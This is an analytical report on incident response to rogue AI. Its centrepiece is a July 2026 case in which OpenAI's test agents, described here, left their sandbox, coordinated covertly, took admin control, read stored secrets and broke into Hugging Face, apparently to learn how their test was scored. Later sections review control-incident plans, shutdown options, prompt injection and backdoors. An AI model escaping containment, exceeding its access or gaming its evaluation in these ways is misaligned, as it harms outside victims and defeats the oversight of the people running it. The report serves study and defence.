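The medical evidence gives some reason to expect that a playbook would help an experienced security team most with steps people forget under pressure, such as saving evidence before wiping a machine. The primary care trial suggests it would help much less if the staff had never used the tools it mentions. Both predictions are guesses until they are tested in a trial with security teams.

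### From the simulator to a national or AI emergency

None of the trials described here makes the comparison that would settle most of the argument. To make it, researchers would give half the teams a checklist and half none, then present some teams in each group with the crisis on the checklist and others with one that looks similar but needs different treatment. If teams with the wrong checklist did worse than teams with none, critics would be right that a plan can stop people from noticing that a crisis is different. If they did no worse, the case for writing plans on uncertain forecasts would be much stronger. Giving half of each group varied training would show whether that reduces any harm from the wrong checklist.

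Without it, the common summary that scripts help when they fit and hurt when they don't goes beyond the evidence. There is good evidence that fitting scripts help skilled medical teams, but the claim that ill-fitting ones hurt rests on students solving water-jar problems and on pilots whose procedures still applied.

Organizations that rehearse AI incidents could run a small version of the experiment, but it would detect only large effects. Ten pilots per group were enough to detect a jump from 20 to 90 percent success. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent, researchers would need almost 100 teams per group, or almost 200 in total, which is more national crisis teams than any country has available.

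Scale changes the task as well as the statistics. An operating team works in one room and knows who does what, while a government in a pandemic has to coordinate thousands of people. We can probably learn little from a single team's script about how well a ministry will use a 70-page strategy, especially when the obstacle is a shortage of laboratories rather than a forgotten step.

The checklists also drew on doctors' experience with a great many real patients, which showed which steps save lives in a cardiac arrest. Planners have no comparable record of which actions stop a rogue AI. If a trial showed that a playbook cut the share of missed steps from 23 to 6 percent, it would prove only that responders had followed the playbook more closely. If a step was wrong, following it more often would make the outcome worse.

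These simulators also had no opponent trying to defeat the people being tested. Varied practice may help more against a human attacker or a capable AI system, because predictable responses are easier to exploit, but researchers would have to test this with an opponent that adapts.

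## How responders handled the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Responders faced an adaptive opponent in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests before the breach, but repeatedly mistook what they saw for a more familiar kind of problem.

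The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running commands and using software tools. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well they could hack. Most of what is known about the response comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026.

| Date | What responders learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
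| July 5 | A server that supplied software to the tests had failed and showed signs of a takeover | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face had found an intrusion by AI agents but did not know which model was behind it | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI had learned of the disclosure | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
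| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Connected the two incidents, then disclosed its role |
| July 23–29 | Several versions of the main model existed | Shut them down and locked their weights |

### The alert of June 27

The security tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which ones respond. Intruders do this, but a model taking a hacking test might do it too. Responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages through the software server and using it to reach other parts of the network.

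The usual routine for an alert is to find its source and decide whether it is hostile. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the activity to a test, but that did not show that the activity was an acceptable part of the test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, so the message board was a sign that the isolation had failed. The agents had also gained administrator access to the server the day before, which responders did not discover until July 5.

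OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have reasoned that a hacking test was bound to set off security tools and that nothing outside the company seemed to be at risk. OpenAI also does not say who made the final decision, if anyone did, since its report states only that the staff "advised". The staff probably improvised this advice, because OpenAI did not begin to define which kinds of model behavior require escalation until after the breach.

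### The July 5 repair

The server failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and changes that showed someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after the reported time of discovery. They also blocked the flaw that had given the agents control and reported it to the server's developer. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.

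This was a quick and mostly sensible response to a compromised server, but the routine works only if repairing the server shuts the intruder out. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company started new ones on July 7. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. That afternoon, they set up a new message board using a different method.

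Rebuilding the server, which was the planned action in the worm model's terms, took hours. The false start was much longer, because OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that agents were getting out again. The repair assumed that the tests could no longer reach the internet. An assumption check for any successful outside connection would have given responders about three days to act before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

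Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". He spoke with hindsight, but monitoring a server closely after someone has taken it over is ordinary advice, and following it doesn't require foreseeing an attack on another company.

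OpenAI also kept adding agents. More joined the message board as the company launched new batches on July 10 and 11, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by three researchers whom METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent to investigate. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

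Activity fell after many of the runs ended on July 12, for reasons the researchers could not determine. OpenAI's responders had not intervened. Forlini (2026) emphasizes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not learn of its agents' breach of Hugging Face until about a week after it happened.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face treated the event as a break-in by an outside attacker, which was accurate enough for most purposes. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and hired forensic specialists. None of these steps required it to know who the attacker was, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the agents.

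The intrusion was still unusual enough to require some improvisation. Investigators first tried to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, but these refused requests containing real attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

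This was adaptive improvisation, because Hugging Face already had the computers and staff to run such a model. It now advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before an incident, which would make this step planned rather than improvised. After the agents spread through its systems over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

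Hugging Face had treated the attack as a crime and reported it to law enforcement, and after OpenAI came forward it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### How OpenAI made the connection

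When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it treated the breach as a supplier's problem. It asked whether its own data had leaked, which is the routine question when a supplier is breached. The routine does not include asking whether the customer's own systems caused the breach.

Hugging Face had publicly blamed autonomous agents running on an unknown model, which was a clue that OpenAI's agents might be responsible. OpenAI had been running agents on hacking tests, and less than two weeks earlier it had found a server that they had taken over. The clue was weaker than it looks now, because many other people have access to capable agents, but OpenAI could have checked its own test logs with little effort.

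The July 19 alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. Responders investigated it as suspicious use of credentials, traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Such credentials might let an intruder interfere with the tool responders use to track intrusions.

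OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face through the routine step of notifying the issuer of stolen credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI asked for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials on July 20 and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation.

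So a routine that OpenAI was using for a narrower problem revealed what kind of event this was, much as protocols helped the trauma center's staff notice a wrong diagnosis. Luck may also have played a part. The companies have not said when Hugging Face found the server's name. If Hugging Face already had it on July 17, OpenAI could have settled the matter three days sooner, and prevented the July 19 intrusion into its own systems, by asking whether it was involved.

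### Shutting the models down

Once OpenAI made the connection, it stopped trying to keep the tests running. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym entirely, cut off most of the research environment's network access and removed the software server from it. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced its role and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

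By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. They had also locked the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

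To shut down a model, responders need a list of every copy, and the late discovery suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete one. They probably could not stop all the evaluations at once either, because in late August the company was still developing a tool to find and halt them across all its systems.

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it does not say in its technical report which of these steps the plan specified. The overall response may therefore have been less improvised than it looks. It was more cautious than the company's response in early July. Staff resumed work case by case, under new restrictions and monitoring, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, was still on hold in late August.

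### Explanations for the delay

Responders may have followed routines that did not fit the breach. This explains the July 5 repair well and resembles the failure Dekker describes, in which people keep following a procedure that no longer suits the situation. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, writing that agents' behavior can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A security team would naturally ask how an intruder got in, whereas an alignment team, which studies whether models act as their developers intend, might have asked why the agents tried to get out and whether they would try again.

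On June 27, however, the problem seems to have been a missing rule. OpenAI had on-call staff, a security process and a response plan, but it is now specifying which behaviors to escalate, who must respond and who may stop a test. These correspond to the trigger and the chain of authority in a response plan, and OpenAI would hardly need to add them if its existing plan had made them clear for misbehaving models.

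In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes part of the problem to warnings that did not reach the right people. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and had also seen instances of forbidden internet access. On-call staff learned of the board on June 27. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

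This is strong evidence that communication failed, but better communication might not have been enough. The people who handled the June 27 alert knew about the board and still advised against stopping. On July 5, the leaders knew that someone had taken administrator control of a server the tests used, and the tests resumed two days later. According to Kirchhelle, British officials also received warnings about pandemics and did not act on them.

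The company may also have had weak incentives to stop. Halting a test delays research immediately, while on June 27 the harm from continuing was still hypothetical. OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so staff could see a halt as bad for safety. After the breach, the company accepted what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It could evidently tolerate stopping when it thought the danger was serious, although by then the public was watching.

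There is no direct evidence that anyone weighed research delays against safety on June 27 or July 7, so the incentive explanation is plausible but unproven. Another possibility is that fewer experts were available to question the first diagnosis, since June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends.

The lack of a clear trigger best explains why the June run continued. A repair routine that didn't fit the problem and poor communication probably reinforced each other in the July restart, because leaders who knew about the message board would have had more reason to doubt that fixing the server was enough.

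### OpenAI's revised incident process

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, to its existing response plan. It will sort behaviors by severity and define the response to each level. The behaviors it intends to include are:

- attempts to get around the boundaries of a test
- unauthorized coordination between agents or between separate runs
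- attempts to get past another organization's security controls

The protocol will also name the required teams and clarify who decides whether to pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The company is expanding its automated monitoring of models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who can then end the experiment.

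OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops a run unless somebody can show that the alert is false. If both targets are met, the pause should come within about an hour of the monitor finding the problem.

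This pre-authorizes an easily reversed action, like the Navy's rule that any sailor can halt flight operations. But unlike the Navy, OpenAI has not said it will protect people who turn out to be wrong, which may affect how they use their 30 minutes.

Some of the changes look more useful than others when applied to the events of June and July. On June 27, responders found both unauthorized coordination and movement through the network, so the list of behaviors would probably have required them to escalate. The 30-minute rule alone might have failed, because "false positive" is ambiguous when the test involves hacking. Staff could have dismissed the alert as the expected result of a legitimate test.

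A pause within 30 minutes of the July 19 alert would have stopped the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alert came from a different security tool. The rule would help most if it covered alerts from both.

The new process gives someone clear authority to approve a restart, but OpenAI has not published what evidence that person must see first. The July 7 restart is the hardest case for this process, because a named official who believed the server was fixed could have approved it too. IANS recommends that companies decide in advance how to isolate a misbehaving agent, and that they investigate before restoring its access. In July, that would have meant finding out what the agents had been doing with the server as well as how they had taken it over.

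False alarms could undermine the system, and OpenAI has not published how often its monitors raise them. If severe alerts are frequent, responders will either interrupt a lot of research or learn to dismiss alerts quickly. The company is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. That would avoid the delay of waiting for a person, but nobody would have the chance to recognize a mistaken alert before it stopped the work.

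OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding because investigators had already used the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this type of behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. Agents might work alone and write down little of their reasoning.

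### The limits of OpenAI's account

OpenAI has reasons to be careful in how it describes the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. Outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them helped with the response. Of the company's two publications of August 26, the technical report concedes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter summary says they "should have".

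OpenAI's admissions are probably reliable, since it had little reason to invent the June 27 advice or the team that saw warning signs in May. Its explanations deserve more doubt, because a company can more easily blame unclear categories and poor communication than say its managers put research speed ahead of caution. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which explanation is right.

It is also unclear who knew about the agents' message board on July 5. Willison's timeline, based on the Black Hat talk, says OpenAI deleted the agents' messages during the repair. The later summary describes the deletion as a side effect of rebuilding the server and says the leaders did not know about the board. Both accounts can be true if the rebuild erased everything. But if engineers deleted the messages on purpose, at least some of the people making the repair knew about the board.

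The METR and Redwood report cannot resolve this. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13. OpenAI's investigation and planned changes were outside their scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their own report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

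Their work does show why outside scrutiny is useful. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. The researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody has examined the human decisions as closely. Hugging Face's account is independent, but it covers only what happened on its own side.

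The case shows that a fast, competent repair can leave the underlying danger in place, and that the people leading a response can be unaware of a warning sign that others in the company know about. It can't show how often either happens. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so a comparison may eventually be possible if those companies publish as much about their responders as about their models.

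The record also does not show how many similar alerts OpenAI's on-call staff had investigated and rightly dismissed. The June 27 advice is harder to excuse if there were only a few than if there were hundreds. With hundreds, it would be a rare mistake in a difficult job, and a rule that would have prevented it might also have stopped many harmless tests. The on-call staff's notes from that day would help, particularly if they show what the staff expected to lose by pausing.

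## Published plans and rehearsals for rogue AI

Until the summer of 2026, people who planned for rogue AI had almost no real cases to work from. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used three invented ones: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and a public model that helps someone develop a biological weapon. They wanted the US government to write a formal plan for each kind of emergency, with triggers for activating it, and to hold regular drills. They conceded in a footnote that "reality will always fail to conform perfectly to a scenario".

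Few of the documents published since then are complete response plans. Most propose what a plan should contain, and some are mainly about prevention. Readers can still examine them as plans by asking what threat each was written for, when the response would start, what responders would do, and on whose authority.

### When a response would begin

The research organization RAND published one of the first reports on the subject, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers define the threat as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They want developers to write escalation protocols, rehearse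 them and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Flexible measures should help if the threat differs from the forecast, but the researchers warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes acting much earlier. Chinese regulators would require developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people build weapons of mass destruction. The proposal covers prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of China's emergency system, but not rescue or recovery. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The new title is more accurate, because the paper compares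 its proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

A capability threshold works best when the danger comes from an ability that somebody has measured. It would have added little in July 2026, because OpenAI was already testing how well its models could hack, and its staff were surprised by where the models did it.

China also has official guidelines that come closer to a response plan. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, a national standards committee sorted security incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four severity levels, and proposed measures for every phase from prevention to recovery. The categories include model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, so the guidelines cover human attackers as well as failures of the AI itself.

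Reporting rules often use harm as a simpler trigger. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such rules should work about as well for unforeseen kinds of incident as for foreseen ones, because nobody has to explain the AI's behavior before reporting the damage. But reporting an incident does not contain it, and the worm that doubles every 24 hours would infect four times as many machines by the two-day deadline.

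Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grade incidents by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, they distinguish three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction

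The threshold between the first two degrees is the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. A government could use the same threshold as a trigger, but the damage might become clear only after the best time to act.

Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, but their detailed advice is about prevention, such as giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. That advice depends less than most on an accurate forecast. They expect loss of control to start with either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and tight permissions limit the damage from both.

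### Responses matched to the type of incident

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes furthest in matching actions to threats. He considers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He offers no response plan for the impossible cases, only ways to make them less likely. He divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. An accidental loss of control arises from interactions between systems, for example when many AI agents compete for resources faster than people can intervene.

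| Severity | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints that need human approval |
| Class 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

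Most measures for accidents start automatically and are easy to reset, like the rule that halts stock trading when prices fall too fast. Measures against a hostile AI need approval from progressively higher officials, who keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

The plan therefore depends on responders correctly distinguishing a hostile AI from an accident. If they mistake a hostile AI for an accident, they may reset the system after a short investigation and let the AI start again. The opposite mistake may lead them to keep networks or power off while they search for an opponent that doesn't exist. Gruetzemacher describes accidents in which many systems coordinate in ways that look adversarial, and he acknowledges that he has not worked out how responders would tell these from a hostile AI. He writes that a response should work even if verification is poor,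 yet he requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown and concedes in a footnote that such confidence may not come quickly.

An AI system that a criminal gang or a government directs belongs in neither column, because somebody controls it. Its attacks could still look the same to its victims as a rogue AI's.

Gruetzemacher's trigger could also come too late. He suggests moving to a higher class of measures when the damage is about as great as those measures would cause. Suppose a shutdown does as much harm as 1,600 infected machines, and the 24-hour worm has infected 100. Officials who shut everything down at once suffer the equivalent of 1,700 infections, while those who wait four days for the worm to reach 1,600 suffer 3,200. They should compare the harm a shutdown would do with the harm still to come, and elsewhere Gruetzemacher writes of weighing a shutdown's harm against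 the threat. But the harm still to come is very hard to estimate early in an unfamiliar crisis.

His May 2026 example of the mild end of his scale was an agent that exploits unknown software flaws from inside a data center until its developers detect it, stop it and move later tests somewhere more secure. The July breach followed much the same course.

Michael Vermeer of RAND examined in 2025 how people might stop a rogue AI anywhere in the world. According to Gruetzemacher, the options were using specialized AI tools, shutting down the internet, and disabling electronics over a wide area with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion can produce. Vermeer considered a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. He proposed one AI program to hunt the rogue system and another to compete with it for computing resources, but he was unsure the second would succeed.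 Gruetzemacher adds that the hunting program would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

These are options rather than a plan. Gruetzemacher specifies a trigger and an authority for the most destructive option, the pulse, by placing it in Class 2, which only the highest political leaders could order. A pulse would cause enormous damage (c in the worm model) whether or not a rogue AI was to blame. If the attackers were human, they might resume the attack from another continent.

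Officials might not even be able to cut off a data center's electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully do so fast enough. If the company running the system refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. On-site backup power also kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. Until somebody solves these problems, the more drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's table may not be ready when they are needed, as happened with the barge that Alyeska promised for Prince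 William Sound.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The nearest thing to an official American plan is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies published it after a summer in which several other companies, including Google, reported breaches like OpenAI's.

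The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. Johnson explains that the government now prefers this term. The practices therefore apply to the agents that companies use today as well as to machines that surpass people.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
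| Respond | Collect and analyze evidence; stop the undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

The practices are voluntary and mainly address organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they focus on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies call the threat a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break through the limits its operator has set. The definition covers more than hacking, and their examples include unauthorized payments, contact with outsiders and misuse of physical machinery.

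Each organization sets its own trigger. The agencies ask it to define indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance, and to write a policy that lays out "intended responses to defined scenarios". The organization should also build systems that enforce this policy automatically. This combines a playbook with a strong form of pre-authorization, because a computer can carry out the response before anyone has read the alert.

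NIST, NSA and CISA also expect "new technical solutions" to keep changing how companies apply the practices. The agencies provide, at least partly, for incidents that match none of the defined scenarios. They want companies to watch for unexpected activity and to be able to end an agent's work quickly after any incident or near miss, meaning an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A company could therefore stop an agent whose behavior fits no scenario, provided its staff or monitors identify the behavior as a problem.

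Stopping a test by mistake usually only delays a developer's work. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy agents, where a mistaken stop could do much more harm. For example, automatically shutting down an agent that schedules a hospital's operations could delay patients' care.

Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the risks before deciding. This makes sense for restarts, which OpenAI handled badly on July 7, and the recovery practice addresses the same mistake. But involving executives could slow pauses, because an automatic stop is fast only if nobody has to find an executive and explain the risks first.

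The practices give much less attention to the organizations that a rogue agent attacks. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do want developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, and to coordinate with those affected. But a victim can use such a channel only if it knows whose agent is attacking, and Hugging Face did not know this in July.

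### Whether anyone instructed the AI

The agencies define an action as uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The operator can check fairly quickly whether it directed the action itself, because it has the instructions it gave the agent.

Ruling out an adversary is much harder. An attacker can hide commands in a web page or file that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection, and an agent on a long task may read thousands of pages. Someone may also have given the model a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave in certain circumstances, in which case the operator's logs might contain no command. In the first hours, responders may get lucky and find a malicious instruction, but they can seldom be sure that none exists.

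Some instructions are also ambiguous. If an operator tells an agent to score well on a hacking test, the agent might break into another company to raise its score. The agencies deal with this by counting violations of implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so the July breach would qualify as a control incident. But responders still have to judge what the implicit limits were. OpenAI's staff faced a similar question on June 27.

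If a human attacker caused the behavior through prompt injection or a backdoor, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. It may well be a cybersecurity incident, for which other guidance exists. CISA's draft national plan for cybersecurity incidents (2024) sets out a flexible structure and the roles of government and industry. CISA says it could not have written a step-by-step manual because every incident is different. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency also issued guidance in December 2026 for organizations facing AI-driven attacks.

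A developer and its victim might therefore follow different guidance for the same event, and the developer might have to switch guidance if it found a hidden instruction on the third day. The difference would matter little at first, because in either case responders should stop the agent, save the evidence and warn anyone affected.

The cause matters more once the immediate danger has passed. If a model acted on its own, its developer has to suspect every other copy of that model. If an attacker was directing it, the other copies may be safe, but the attacker can try again with a different model. An incident can also have both causes, as when an attacker starts an agent that then does things the attacker never asked for. The phrase "primary cause" allows for such cases but leaves unclear which guidance responders should follow.

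NIST separates control incidents from cyberattacks differently in its broader work. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people considered attacks on AI systems together with misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST expects to update its general incident response guidelines, so the division may change.

### RAND's exercise with an unclear culprit

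*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise in which participants had to respond before they knew whether they faced a rogue AI. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occurred abroad, and the government could not tell who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

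Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war that required forceful action, including steps to preempt China around Taiwan. They wanted to respond to terrorists with a broad coalition that included China, and to a rogue AI by getting China's rapid help in locking down networks.

A wrong diagnosis here wastes time and also makes later improvisation less likely to succeed. If the United States had spent the first week preparing to fight China, it could hardly expect close cooperation from China in the second. The worm model leaves out this effect, because it assumes that responders whose plan fails can still improvise with the same chance of success as before.

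The players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Better defenses would help against almost any attacker, but isolating a data center doesn't quite fit the label, because it could interrupt services that people depend on and might prove unnecessary.

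The participants said that not knowing whether more attacks would follow pushed them toward aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They also wanted a detailed plan, prepared in advance, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. No group had such a plan to follow or abandon, so their wish for one doesn't show that it would have worked.

The four sessions involved 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One session had only one official. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs. More importantly, the organizers told everyone the right answer after one simulated week, so nobody had to discover a mistaken diagnosis without help.

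### Rehearsed and unrehearsed threats

Other exercises have usually put a person in control of the AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the officials lost whatever influence they had gained through FlowGPT's developer. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

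*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on an exercise in which members of two congressional committees faced Chinese cyber operations during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past operations played China. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another exercise in RAND's series, on a biological threat. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, rehearses more ordinary failures, such as bias in a tool for detecting faked videos.

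In an October report for Axios, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) wrote that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. According to passages quoted in Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026), top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them. They expected the cause to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a runaway AI, but the quoted passages describe preparation for a political crisis, not practice in stopping such a system.

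None of these exercises rehearsed a decision like the one OpenAI's on-call staff faced on June 27, when the company's own test produced an ambiguous alert and nobody outside the company had been hurt. RAND's scenario opened with 26 people already dead. Exercise Cygnus had a similar weakness because it began well into its crisis.

Participants also did not have to deal with an agent that seemed to be acting alone but was following an attacker's hidden instructions, or decide when it was safe to reconnect a network. They also did not face what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, a loss of control in which people come to depend on AI systems over years and lose the skills to manage without them. Companies may rehearse some of these situations privately, since NIST, NSA and CISA now advise them to drill every stage from detection to reporting.

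### Shared assumptions and disagreements

| Document | Expected threat | Trigger | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | An autonomous AI that oversight fails to constrain | None agreed | Developers first, with governments |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction, or an AI that evades control | A dangerous capability | Developers, under rules set by regulators |
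| Stix and colleagues | A misaligned or malfunctioning AI | No specific trigger for a response | Policymakers and developers |
| Gruetzemacher | A hostile AI, or an accident among AI systems | Damage comparable to that of the remedy | Automatic systems for accidents, officials for hostile AI |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An agent's uninstructed actions | Indicators that each organization chooses | Automatic systems, staff and executives |

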